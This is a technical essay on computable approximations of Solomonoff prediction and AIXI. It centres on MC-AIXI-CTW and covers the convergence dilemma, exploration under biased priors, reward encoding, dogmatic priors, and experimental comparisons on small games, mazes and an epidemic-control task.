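Solomonoff mixtures on different machines may predict differently at first, but with probability one their predictions eventually converge. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that computable approximations lose this guarantee. Defenders of Solomonoff prediction appeal to convergence when critics object that it depends on the choice of machine, and to approximations when critics object that it is incomputable. According to Neth, they can't use both answers together. He cites the agent of Veness and colleagues as a concrete approximation, so the argument applies to CTW.

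The predictions of two Solomonoff priors converge because each prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Any event with positive probability under one therefore has positive probability under the other. By a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event then shrinks to zero, with probability one.

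No computable prior can give positive probability to every computable sequence. Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963 by constructing a counterexample for any given prior. At each step, we compute the prior's prediction and write down the less probable bit. The prior never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so the whole sequence has probability zero. The sequence is computable because the prior is. Two approximations can fail on different sequences, so each may give positive probability to sequences that have probability zero under the other. Neth combines this with Nielsen and Stewart's (2018) theorem that at least one of two such priors must give positive probability to polarisation, where shared evidence drives their disagreement towards the maximum.

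CTW provides a simple example. With $D = 0$, it is a KT estimator, and Putnam's construction, starting with a 0, produces the alternating sequence 010101.... The estimator gives each new bit a probability of at most 1/2, however long the pattern continues. With $D = 1$, CTW gives the correct next bit a probability of about 0.999 after 1,000 bits. The predictions can also differ without an adversary who computes them. The $D = 1$ mixture gives half its prior weight to sources in which the latest bit affects the probability of the next one, and for almost all of these the two mixtures' predictions never come to agree.

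Polarisation in this sense isn't always so damaging. On an endless run of zeros, a KT estimator assigns probability zero to "zeros forever", while one that reserves weight for certainty assigns it probability close to one. They disagree as much as possible about the infinite future, but their predictions for any fixed number of steps ahead converge as data accumulate. For two CTW mixtures with different tree weights, the differences in prediction disappear completely if both use the same $D$ and leaf estimator and give every tree some weight.

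Neth considers the reply that an agent's real prior could be the Solomonoff prior, with the approximation only a tool for calculating it. He grants that this would avoid the dilemma but doubts that any physical system can have an incomputable prior, since its behaviour can reflect only what it can compute. Letting the approximation search longer as data arrive doesn't help if the whole procedure is still computable, because Putnam's construction applies to it too.

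Another reply is to accept only approximations that agree about which events are possible. These would converge, but Neth points out that together they would rule out some computable sequences from the start, which is what the Solomonoff prior was meant to avoid. A designer who can't decide between two approximations can average them with equal weights. The average loses at most one bit compared with either, and it handles the alternating sequence as well as the $D = 1$ mixture does, but it fails on another sequence. Neth sees no new difficulty here for subjective Bayesians, who hold that a prior expresses substantive assumptions about the world.

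## How does an agent with such a prior act while it is still learning?

An agent with a size penalty starts with a small model and may choose actions that never reveal what the model leaves out. Experience corrects its predictions about the actions it takes, but not about the ones it avoids. A planner that looked far enough ahead would sometimes try an avoided action to learn from it. Practical agents look only a few cycles ahead, so their designers add random actions or a bonus for trying something new.

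### A distinction the agent never tests

Suppose that in each cycle a light shows green or red with equal probability, and the agent then chooses a safe or a risky action. The safe action always gives a reward of 6. The risky action gives 10 after green and 0 after red. The best policy is to choose the risky action only after green, for an average reward of 8 per cycle.

A model that ignores the light averages the two outcomes of the risky action and values it at 5. An agent that uses only this model always takes the safe action, which yields 6 whatever the light shows, so nothing it experiences contradicts the model. It has no reason to try the risky action after green, because in its model the light makes no difference.

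A mixture also gives some weight $w$ to a model that includes the light. This weight never changes while the agent plays safe, as with the parity machine when the agent only waits. If the larger model is correct, each risky action would double the odds in its favour, because it predicts the reward with certainty while the smaller model gives it probability 1/2.

Hutter gives a medical example of the same problem. Treatment A cured the first patient, and the second died after treatment B. An agent that always picks the treatment with the better record will never find out whether B failed by chance. Veness and colleagues point out that U-Tree, an earlier agent that grows a suffix tree by statistical tests, can settle on a poor set of states that its splitting rule never corrects.

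### Why a Bayesian planner needs forced exploration

A planner that uses the whole mixture can account for the value of a test. In the light example, the risky action after green has an expected reward of $5 + 5w$, which exceeds 6 when $w$ is above 0.2. When $w$ is below 0.2, trying the risky action as a test lowers the immediate expected reward but may increase later rewards.

A sensible test is to take the risk after every green light until it pays 0, which rules out the larger model. If the plan includes $g$ green lights, counting the present one, the expected gain over always playing safe is

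$$4wg - 2(1-w)(1-2^{-g})$$

If the larger model is right, each green light brings 4 extra units. If the smaller model is right, each try loses 1 unit on average, and the agent makes slightly fewer than two tries before it gets a 0. The test is worthwhile when the expression is positive.

| Weight of the larger model | Green lights needed | Average length of plan in cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 5 | 9 |
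| 1/100 | 50 | 99 |
| 1/1,024 | 512 | 1,023 |

Veness and colleagues planned between 2 and 12 cycles ahead in their experiments, which is long enough only for the test in the first row. They explain that AIXI, as a mathematical definition, can plan to the end of its life, but a real agent cannot, even with Monte Carlo sampling. They therefore use the longest fixed horizon they can compute and sometimes make the agent act at random. They expect this to work in many environments because a short plan is often enough once the agent knows how its environment behaves. However, they list the need for forced exploration as one of their agent's two main limitations.

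At time $t$, the agent takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon\gamma^t$. For the Tiger problem, $\varepsilon = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9999$, so the chance of a random action is still 36% after 10,000 cycles but below 1% after 50,000. Over an unlimited run, the agent is expected to take about 9,900 random actions.

In the light example, eight random uses of the risky action raise $w$ from 1/1,024 to just above 0.2, after which even a one-cycle plan includes the risky action after green. If one action in ten is random, those eight uses take about 160 cycles. Random exploration works quickly here because a single action reveals the difference. It is much slower when the agent has to take several correct actions in a row, as in the corridors that Murjani and Patel tested.

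### Rewards predicted one bit at a time

MC-AIXI-CTW predicts rewards bit by bit, like the rest of the percept. Veness and colleagues add a constant so that no reward is negative, then write each reward as an ordinary binary number. The reward the agent expects from an untried action therefore depends on this code. The figures below come from a calculation with this code and the KT estimator, not from a published source.

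In an 8-bit reward, the top bit is worth 128. If it has been 0 on all $n$ visits to a context, the KT estimator gives it a probability of $\frac{1/2}{n+1}$ of being 1 on the next visit. This adds $64/(n+1)$ to the expected reward, which is 64 before any visits, 6.4 after nine and 0.64 after 99.

The other seven bits have errors of the same kind. If the trees for all eight bits use the same context and don't split on one another, the expected reward after rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$ is

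$$\frac{r_1 + \dots + r_n + 127.5}{n+1}$$

This is the average the agent would have if it had received one extra reward of 127.5, the midpoint of the 8-bit range.

The middle of the range can be above or below the rewards the agent usually gets. In the Tiger problem, the rewards are −100, −1 and 10. If the code for −100 is 0, the 7-bit range runs from −100 to 27, and its middle is −36.5. This is below the reward of −1 for listening, so an agent that has only ever listened and looks one cycle ahead would never open a door. In Extended Tiger, a variant where the agent must stand up before it can open a door, the reward for the gold is 30 instead of 10, and the code needs an eighth bit. The range now runs from −100 to 155, and its middle is 27.5, so the same agent with the same tree prior would try the other actions.

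CTW reduces the effect by averaging with shorter contexts. Suppose the top bit has always been 0, and the current history first differs from all earlier ones at depth $d$. Trees that split down to that depth have a prior weight of $2^{-d}$ on this history, and a run of zeros cannot raise that weight, because splitting does not improve the prediction of a constant bit. New contexts therefore add at most $64/2^d$ to the expected reward. With $d = 10$ and 1,000 earlier visits to the shorter contexts, the total is about 0.13 instead of 64.

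Averaging helps less with an untried action, because the action's bits are among the most recent in the history. In Extended Tiger, three observation bits separate the action from the reward, so an untried action leads to a new context at depth 4 or 5. The top bit can then add as much as 4 units, which is far less than 64 but still enough to make the action look better than listening.

The planner samples rewards instead of calculating their average, so a small prediction error can appear as a rare, large reward. After the top reward bit has been 0 in a context 999 times, one sample in 2,000 still sets it to 1. If a decision uses 500 simulations that each pass through this context once, the chance of at least one such sample is 22%. If an action has 50 simulations, one such sample raises its estimated value by about 2.6.

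Reserving prior weight at each leaf for the hypothesis that a bit never changes, as described earlier, would reduce the top bit's contribution after 1,000 zeros from 0.064 to about 0.002. It would help much less on the first few visits, when that contribution is largest.

### When a ΦMDP agent changes its map

In Hutter's algorithm, a ΦMDP agent looks for a better map in every cycle and switches as soon as it finds one with a lower cost. A switch changes the agent's states, transition counts, action values and exploration bonus all at once.

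The exploration bonus comes from an imaginary state with a very high reward. For each action in each state, Hutter adds one imaginary transition to this state. After $n$ real uses of an action in a state, the estimated chance of reaching the imaginary state is $1/(n+1)$, so the agent prefers actions it has rarely tried. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) introduced this method and showed that, with a suitably high imaginary reward, an agent finds a near-optimal policy for an MDP in polynomial time. This guarantee assumes the states stay the same.

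Suppose the agent has used an action 99 times in one state, so the chance of reaching the imaginary state is 1/100. A new map then splits the state in two, and all 99 uses fall in one half. In the other half, the chance rises to 1. The imaginary reward also rises, because Hutter makes it grow with the number of states. The agent now has a strong incentive to go to the half where it hasn't used the action and try it there.

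Merging two states has the opposite effect, because an action tried in only one of them counts as tested in both. In the light example, if the map leaves out the light, the risky action counts as well tested after 99 uses, even if all 99 followed a red light. The bonus therefore encourages the agent to test distinctions already in its map, and any evidence it finds for new ones is incidental.

Hutter suggests starting the action values from the old estimates. Both states created by a split get the old value, and a merged state gets the average of the two old values. The agent then solves the equations for the new MDP, so these starting values affect only how long the calculation takes.

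Starting values matter more in Q-learning, which corrects its estimates gradually. Nguyen and colleagues recommend initial estimates of at least $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ is now the discount factor. No policy can earn more than this, which is 1,000 when the largest reward is 10 and $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that resets every estimate to this level after a switch will try all the actions again, whereas copying the old estimates removes this incentive to explore in the new states.

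Good behaviour can also remove the evidence for a good map. In the light example, a map that includes the light needs 1 bit per cycle to encode its states. A map that ignores the light saves this bit and adds at most 1 bit for each risky action, so Hutter's original cost never favours the better map.

Nguyen and colleagues give the state code a weight of 0.1 and the reward code 0.9, and begin with a phase of random actions. In that phase, the weighted code length is 0.1 bits per cycle for the better map and 0.45 for the map that ignores the light, so the agent selects the better map. It then takes the risky action only after green, and always receives a reward of 10 when it does. The map that ignores the light can now predict these rewards from the action alone, while the better map still needs 0.1 bits per cycle. Leaving aside the penalty for frequencies, the worse map has the shorter weighted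 code again once the history is about 14 times as long as the random phase. If the agent switches back, it takes the risky action after red as well, until it has received enough zero rewards to select the better map again.

A CTW mixture does not have this problem, because a stretch of equally good predictions leaves the models' relative weights unchanged.

### How a bad prior can stop AIXI from exploring

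AIXI plans as far ahead as its definition requires, but its prior can still keep it from exploring. For any computable policy $\pi$, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than some small amount $\varepsilon$.

The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and adds an environment $\nu$. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

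$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Following $\pi$ therefore never changes the relative weights of the two parts. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent always assigns a probability of about 99% to permanent punishment for deviating, so it values a deviation at 0.0099 at most. An agent that expects 0.2 from $\pi$ will not deviate, even if another action would actually give a reward of 1 forever.

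The same prior barely affects prediction. It contains the old mixture with a weight of 1/200, so it raises the bound on total squared error by at most $\ln 200$, about 5.3.

Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for an AIXI with a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles. The machine scrambles the actions so that the first $m$ percepts do not depend on them, so every policy looks equally good. CTW starts with a similar tie because every bit has probability 1/2 after every action, but data soon break the tie.

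The tree prior rules out much of the dogmatic construction. It fixes each tree's weight by its shape, so nobody can give half the weight to one chosen environment. A tree with a depth limit also cannot enforce a policy that depends on events older than that limit. The KT estimator adds another safeguard: if a tree treats an untried action separately, the action's expected reward is in the middle of the range instead of 0.

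A small tree can still describe a trap if the percepts inside the trap are recognisable, since each one then predicts another like it. The KT prior gives zero weight to a trap with no escape, as it does to any certainty, but it allows traps that outlast the agent's life. For a single leaf, the prior weight of escape probabilities below one in a million is about 1 in 1,600.

However, the weights still do not change for trees that differ only in contexts the agent's policy never reaches. An unfavourable expectation about untried actions, such as the one in the Tiger problem's reward code, can then last until the agent tries one of them at random. Leike and Hutter note that Bayesian agents in general are vulnerable to dogmatic priors if someone can choose the weights freely. A designer who uses CTW has less freedom, but still chooses the splitting probabilities, the bit order and the range of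 rewards.

Extra exploration can overcome a bad prior. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, explores enough for its average value to approach the optimum in every computable environment, whichever universal machine it uses. Leike and Hutter object that it must take exploratory actions that, by its own estimates, will probably lose a lot of reward or be dangerous. They add that an agent can approach the optimum in this sense by entering a trap, because the best it can do from then on is easy to learn.

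Another remedy is to make the agent optimistic, so that it plans as if the most rewarding model still consistent with its history were true. In the light example, such an agent takes the risk after the first green light, however small the weight $w$ is. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) shows that a simple optimistic agent eventually acts optimally if the true environment belongs to a known, finite class of deterministic environments.

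### When the agent should eventually act well

Veness and colleagues argue that MC-AIXI-CTW can approach the best possible average reward in environments that meet three conditions:

- **Bounded memory:** the next percept depends only on the current action and a fixed number of recent cycles.
- **Stationarity:** the same recent history leads to the same probabilities at any time.
- **Ergodicity:** some policy makes every possible recent history occur infinitely often, so the agent can recover from any mistake.

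Their theorem concerns a mixture over a countable class of such environments, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent plans to the end of its life in every cycle. As its lifespan grows, its average reward per cycle approaches the optimum in every environment in the class. A policy with this property is called self-optimising. Leike and Hutter likewise name ergodic MDPs with an unbounded planning horizon as an exception to their negative results. In a long enough life, even a test with a small chance of success is worth running. In the light example, where the weight is 1/1,024, the test is worth running once about 1,000 cycles remain.

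The theorem doesn't strictly apply to CTW, as Veness and colleagues admit, because the KT estimator averages over a continuous range of leaf probabilities, which makes the class of models uncountable. They suggest replacing each KT estimator with a mixture over a fine grid of probabilities, which would behave almost identically and make the class countable. The guarantee would then cover environments whose probabilities lie exactly on the grid, and others only approximately. Veness and colleagues leave open whether a similar theorem holds for continuous mixtures.

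The KT prior also implies ergodicity. It puts all its weight on leaf probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so any percept can follow any history, and an agent that acts at random will see every recent history repeatedly. MC-AIXI-CTW therefore plans as if every mistake were reversible, and it will underestimate the danger in an environment that contains a trap.

There is also a gap between the theorem and the agent that Veness and colleagues ran, which plans at most 12 cycles ahead. Their separate bound on errors in expected reward applies to short plans, but only for a fixed policy, and an agent can accurately estimate the value of always playing safe without learning whether another policy would earn more. Random actions narrow the gap but don't close it, because their total number is limited and in some environments the larger model may need more of them to gain enough weight.

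## What have experiments with these agents shown?

Agents that use context trees have learned to play small games well without being given the rules, as long as the last few cycles contained the information they needed. One of them also learned to control a simulated epidemic, after its designers replaced raw history bits with logical features. The evidence about the tree prior itself is much weaker, because almost every comparison also changed the planner, the features or the amount of exploration.

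### The first test games

In 2010, Veness and colleagues ran the first large set of experiments, testing MC-AIXI-CTW on nine games and mazes, including Tiger and Extended Tiger. In two of the mazes, a row of four cells and a 4×4 grid, every observation is the same, so the agent has to infer its position from its moves and rewards. In the cheese maze, a mouse can tell which neighbouring cells are walls, but several cells look alike. The agent also played tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, and Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards. The largest test was a version of Pacman.

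In each game, the agent first learned while taking some actions at random. At various points, Veness and colleagues switched off the random actions and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table shows how much experience and search the agent needed for near-optimal play in the eight smaller games. Dividing the context depth by the number of bits in a cycle gives the number of past cycles that the trees could use.

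| Game | Bits per cycle | Context depth in bits | Context in cycles | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row of four cells | 3 | 32 | 10.7 | 5,000 | 250 |
| Cheese maze | 11 | 96 | 8.7 | 2,500 | 500 |
| Tiger | 11 | 96 | 8.7 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Extended Tiger | 13 | 96 | 7.4 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 4×4 grid | 4 | 96 | 24 | 25,000 | 500 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 25 | 64 | 2.6 | 500,000 | 2,500 |
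| Rock-paper-scissors | 6 | 32 | 5.3 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Kuhn poker | 8 | 42 | 5.3 | 5,000,000 | 250 |

Kuhn poker required 2,000 times as much experience as the cheese maze, although the poker agent needs to remember only its card and the opponent's last move. One likely reason is that good play in Kuhn poker gains so little. Against an opponent who plays a Nash equilibrium strategy, the best possible average is 1/18 of a chip per round, while every round wins or loses at least one chip. Even over 5,000 rounds, the measured average has a standard error of about 0.014 chips, a quarter of that best possible gain. In the cheese maze, by contrast, bumping into a wall loses the agent 10 points every time.

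In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. An agent that plays paper against the repeated rock and otherwise plays at random averages 0.1 per round. To do better, it has to play scissors on purpose so that the opponent sometimes wins with rock, then play paper in the next round. This strategy averages 0.25, which is what MC-AIXI-CTW scored.

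On the 4×4 grid, the agent averaged 0.24, or one visit to the goal every 4.2 moves. An agent that could see its position would average 0.31, because the other 15 cells are 3.2 moves from the goal on average. The agent scored lower because it had to search for the goal without seeing its position.

### Comparison with two older agents

Veness and colleagues compared their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, with U-Tree and with Active-LZ, which adapts the Lempel-Ziv compression method to predict percepts. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or did better than both in every game tested. Active-LZ improved steadily but much more slowly. U-Tree did well in most games, but its statistical tests were so slow that 50,000 cycles could take two days.

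Tic-tac-toe shows why predicting a percept bit by bit can help. The game has 19,683 possible observations, and Active-LZ has to go through every possible percept in each cycle, which made it too slow to run. MC-AIXI-CTW encodes the board in 18 bits and can split on some of them while ignoring the rest.

Veness and colleagues credit part of their agent's advantage over Active-LZ to the tree prior. Both methods must learn parameters in every context, but CTW gives most of the weight to trees whose contexts have received enough data to be reliable. They also credit search, which MC-AIXI-CTW uses to work out the value of an action, so it doesn't have to learn a value for every context as well.

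### The contribution of search

Veness and colleagues measured the planner's effect by keeping the learned models and replacing the tree search with a simpler method. This method simulates many futures for each possible first action, choosing all later actions at random, then takes the first action with the highest average reward.

| Game | Tree search | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | −0.97 |
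| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The scores for the other three games were identical. Extended Tiger is the exception because a planner that acts at random after the first step rarely completes the required sequence of listening while sitting, standing up, and then opening the right door. Veness and colleagues suspect that the two planners otherwise did equally well because the games were modest and learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

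### Pacman with limited sight

The Pacman game is far larger, with about $10^{60}$ underlying states. The agent moves through a 17×17 maze that it can't see as a whole. Its 16-bit observation encodes which adjacent cells are walls, whether a ghost or food is in direct view in each direction, roughly how near the closest food is, and whether a power pill is active. The agent loses 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall, and 50 for being caught by a ghost. It gains 10 points for eating a pellet and 100 for clearing the maze.

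The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Its score improved with more experience and with more search. In long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby, it sometimes behaved erratically.

Either the model or the planner could be causing the erratic behaviour, and Veness and colleagues don't test which. A cycle takes 26 bits, so a context of 96 bits covers fewer than four cycles, and after a few steps along a corridor the agent can no longer use what it saw before entering. The planner also looks only four moves ahead. If no food is within reach, all the moves along the corridor appear to carry the same penalty, and small errors in the simulations determine which way the agent goes.

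They acknowledge that the agent will perform poorly if no suffix tree of bounded depth predicts the environment well, and that it will need a prohibitive amount of experience if only a large tree does. They consider it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

### One tree or a mixture of trees

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether an agent needs the whole mixture. Their agent takes 5,000 random actions, searches for a single tree with a low ΦMDP cost, and then uses Q-learning with the tree's leaves as states. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, U-Tree and Active-LZ on four of the same games and averaged the results over ten runs.

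| Game | States in the chosen tree | Result against MC-AIXI-CTW |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 34 | Both optimal after 5,000 cycles |
| Tiger | 39 | Equal from 10,000 cycles |
| Cheese maze | 43 | Slightly worse at 5,000 cycles, equal from 10,000 |
| Kuhn poker | 89 | Comparable |

U-Tree and Active-LZ did worse overall, and both lost money at poker. The single-tree agent finished in minutes and needed far less memory than MC-AIXI-CTW, which took hours. In Tiger, MC-AIXI-CTW can add as many as 909 nodes to its context trees with each percept, or about 45 million after 50,000 cycles. The single-tree agent stores one value for each of three actions in each of 39 states.

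Nguyen and colleagues used the same settings in every game and did not fine-tune them, which makes the result more convincing. However, they omitted error bars, and they acknowledge that all four games suit context-tree methods. The 5,000 random actions at the start also give the search a broad sample of each game, which would be much harder to obtain in a game where random play rarely makes progress.

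They write that all three agents that succeeded on Tiger eventually learned to listen twice, open the indicated door if the reports agree, and otherwise listen once more and follow the majority. This can't be the best policy. When the reports split two to one, the majority door is right only 85% of the time, and opening it loses 6.5 points on average. The policy as described would earn about 0.33 per cycle, whereas an agent that keeps listening until one door is ahead by two reports would earn about 1.08. MC-AIXI-CTW scored 1.12 in the evaluation by Veness and colleagues, so the published description probably simplifies what the agents did.

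### Environments drawn at random by program length

Designers picked all these games by hand. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, instead drew test environments from a distribution much like the Solomonoff prior. The universal intelligence measure is an agent's expected total reward summed over all computable environments, each weighted by $2^{-K}$. They estimated it by generating random programs one symbol at a time, running each program as an environment and averaging the agent's rewards. This procedure generates short programs more often, so the average needs no further weighting.

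Legg and Veness used BF, a very small programming language with eight instructions, and added a ninth that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's latest and earlier actions, then outputs a reward between −100 and 100 and an observation. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, which removed about 10% of the sample. They ran every remaining program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

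As Legg and Veness increased the context depth of MC-AIXI, its score appeared to level off at a depth of 8 bits, although the error bars were too wide to be sure. Of these experiments, theirs comes closest to testing a tree prior by the standard the ideal agent is designed to meet.

One possible reason for the plateau is that random BF programs rarely depend on old events. Suppose the nine instructions and the end marker are equally likely, and the input lists the latest action first. A program that bases the reward on the action from $k$ cycles earlier can then read the input $k+1$ times and output the last value. Each additional cycle of delay takes one more instruction and makes the program ten times less likely. (A loop would shorten the program for a very long delay.)

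The tree prior could produce the same plateau even if old events did matter. Before any data arrive, the trees that use the ninth-latest bit on a given history have a total weight of $2^{-9}$, or about 0.2%. An agent with a short life may never see enough data to raise that weight, and allowing deeper trees would then hardly change its predictions.

Legg and Veness stress that the choice of language matters for limited agents. A language built around lists would favour environments with list-like structure, and one built around logic would favour environments with logical rules. MC-AIXI's plateau at 8 bits could therefore change if the tests used a language other than BF.

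### Changing the prior in a small maze

Few experiments have changed an agent's prior on purpose. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter did so in a 10×10 maze with a hidden dispenser. The agent starts in the top-left corner, loses 1 point for each move and 10 for hitting a wall, and receives 100 points with a fixed probability in each cycle it spends at the dispenser. Their agents plan with the same Monte Carlo tree search as MC-AIXI-CTW but don't use context trees.

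In the simplest model class, the agent knows the maze and considers 100 hypotheses, one for each possible position of the dispenser. Apart from the encoded position, their programs are the same length, so program length can't rank them. Aslanides and colleagues therefore numbered the positions row by row from the top left and treated lower numbers as simpler. An agent that acted on the simplest hypothesis not yet ruled out did much better than a Bayesian agent that started with equal weights on all 100.

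This is because low numbers correspond to positions near the start. The first agent checks the nearby cells thoroughly, while the Bayesian agent goes deeper into the maze and often leaves closer cells unexplored. The advantage comes from numbering the positions in an order that happens to match how long they take to reach, so numbering them from the opposite corner would presumably remove it.

The two agents also plan differently, the first with one hypothesis at a time and the second with the weighted average of all 100. Their planners look only six moves ahead, so from the starting corner they can reach at most 28 of the 100 cells. Aslanides and colleagues found that the Bayesian agent did worse when the dispenser always paid out than when it paid out 75% of the time, although the first case should be easier. They explain that the agent quickly rules out so many hypotheses that the remaining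 ones often place the dispenser more than six moves away. Planning with a single hypothesis did not by itself solve the problem, since an agent that draws one at random, according to the current weights, and follows it for a while did worse than the Bayesian agent. This was partly because the hypothesis it drew often placed the dispenser too far away for the planner to reach.

Changing the model class also had a large effect. In a second version, the agent didn't know the maze's layout and estimated the contents of each tile separately. It earned considerably more reward on average than the agent with the first model class, because having more to learn kept it exploring for longer. The first agent was more likely to get stuck with a poor policy. A Bayesian agent's behaviour can thus depend on how much its models leave uncertain, as well as on the weights it gives them.

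### Logical features and a simulated epidemic

Yang-Zhao and colleagues ran the most ambitious test so far of an agent with a tree prior, using an epidemic task. Like MC-AIXI-CTW, their agent predicts with CTW and plans by tree search, but its context trees split on yes-or-no tests of the history instead of raw bits.

They began with four simpler problems, including the same rock-paper-scissors game and a standard benchmark in which a taxi picks up and delivers passengers. They compared their agent with U-Tree and PARSS-DT, another method that builds states by repeated splitting, and gave all three the same list of tests. Their agent matched or outperformed both methods in all four problems. Neither U-Tree nor PARSS-DT did well in the taxi problem or in a game called Jackpot, but U-Tree did well in the other two.

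In the epidemic task, a disease spreads through a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 contacts, taken from real email records. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, but the agent sees only an imperfect test result, or none, for each person. The task ranks people by how many of the shortest paths in the network run through them. At each step, the agent can do nothing, quarantine a chosen share of people from the top of this ranking, or vaccinate one fifth of the ranking, which need not be the top fifth. The agent loses 1 point per person per step for quarantine and 0.5 for vaccination. It also loses points for positive tests, and gains 2 points per person for ending the epidemic.

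The original agent could not have handled this. Each person's test result has three possible values, so at two bits per person, one observation takes 2,266 bits. A 96-bit context would cover about 4% of that.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues generated 1,489 possible tests, such as whether the observed infection rate in part of the network exceeds some level, and used their selection method to pick a small set of them. With a weak vaccine, the resulting agent learned to quarantine people in almost every step and ended the epidemic quickly. With a strong vaccine, it learned to mostly vaccinate and to use quarantine only at certain moments. U-Tree and PARSS-DT did not improve.

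The most informative comparison changed only the selected tests, keeping the same planner and rule for weighting trees. When Yang-Zhao and colleagues chose the tests with a standard random forest, a common machine-learning method, the agent's average reward fell during training and its actions showed no clear pattern. The choice of tests therefore determined whether the agent learned anything useful.

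Two vaccinations give a person the maximum immunity, but even the better agent never learned that further ones are wasted. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that the 1,489 tests didn't contain enough information to isolate this fact, so no weighting of the trees could have revealed it.

### Networks trained on random programs

*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) approximates the Solomonoff ideal differently, by training neural networks on the output of many random programs run on universal Turing machines. A trained network predicts the rest of a new sequence from its beginning, without explicitly averaging over models. The results suggest that such data can teach networks general prediction strategies.

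In this approach, the training distribution takes the place of a prior. Short programs produce more of the training data, so simple patterns get more weight, as they do under the Solomonoff prior. The calculation doesn't use a count of states or contexts. However, the designer has to limit the length and running time of the programs, and the network approximates only the mixture of programs within those limits.

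If a network's average training error under the universal mixture is $\eta$, its error in an environment $\mu$ with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ can be about $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$ without raising the average above $\eta$. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that errors of this order do occur for infinitely many computable environments. With $\eta = 0.001$ and a 20-bit program, the error could be about 1,000, so a network can do well on average and still fail badly in environments with moderately long programs. CTW computes its mixture exactly, so it has no training error of this kind, but its mixture covers far fewer environments.

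### Predicting rewards without a planner

The most recent comparison is in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which introduces AIQI-CTW, an agent that keeps the context trees but has no planner. For each possible action, the agent uses CTW to predict the discounted total of its next few rewards, rounded to one of 9 or 13 levels. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, except when it explores at random.

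A total is known only after all its rewards have arrived, so the agent divides the work among several CTW models. On the 4×4 grid, where each total covers 12 cycles, it uses 12 models, and each receives a new total every 12 cycles. Over 100,000 cycles, each model learns from about 8,300 totals.

The experiments covered rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs of each. AIQI-CTW learned for 100,000 cycles. MC-AIXI-CTW learned for 5,000 cycles and stopped after 10,000 in total, to keep the running time manageable. Both used the same context depths. At equal computing time, AIQI-CTW did better in all three games because it chooses actions much faster.

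This result is weak evidence about which agent learns more from the same experience. In the earlier experiments, MC-AIXI-CTW needed 10,000 cycles to reach near-optimal play in rock-paper-scissors, 25,000 on the grid and five million in Kuhn poker. The new comparison also reduced its search, most severely on the grid, where it fell from 500 simulations per action to 40, an average of ten for each of the four possible moves. According to the published settings, more than three quarters of its actions during the learning period were random. Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, who designed AIQI, note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

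### What the tests cannot separate

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the tree prior on an agent's reward. In the games of Veness and colleagues, the agents also learned from different experience, so an agent with a worse model could have earned more reward because it had better data. Active-LZ took 95% of its actions at random, while U-Tree took between 5% and 20%. For MC-AIXI-CTW, the number of random actions varied by game, from about 90 in the row of four cells to about 390,000 in the first 500,000 cycles of tic-tac-toe.

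Veness and colleagues replaced the single context tree of their first agent with a separate tree for each percept bit. This changed both the encoding and the prior weight of every possible model. The scores stayed the same or improved slightly, which could mean that the prior matters little in such games, or that a better encoding made up for a less suitable prior.

Final scores are also a poor measure of the prior's influence. In Kuhn poker, each round is independent of the ones before it, so the last 8 bits of history contain everything relevant to the next percept. If all seven trees split on every one of those bits, and on the bits of the current percept that the agent already knows, their total penalty would be about 65,000 bits, or 0.013 bits per cycle over five million cycles. The trees the agent needs are much smaller, so their penalty is lower still. The prior has far more influence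 in the first few thousand cycles, but the agent is also taking many random actions then, which is enough to keep its rewards low.

A direct test would train several CTW models on the same recorded history, each with a different splitting probability. The same planner could then use each model for a few thousand cycles without random actions. CTW runs equally fast with any splitting probability, so the test would need little more than repeated runs of the existing agent. Stopping the recording at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 cycles would show how long the choice of prior affects the reward.
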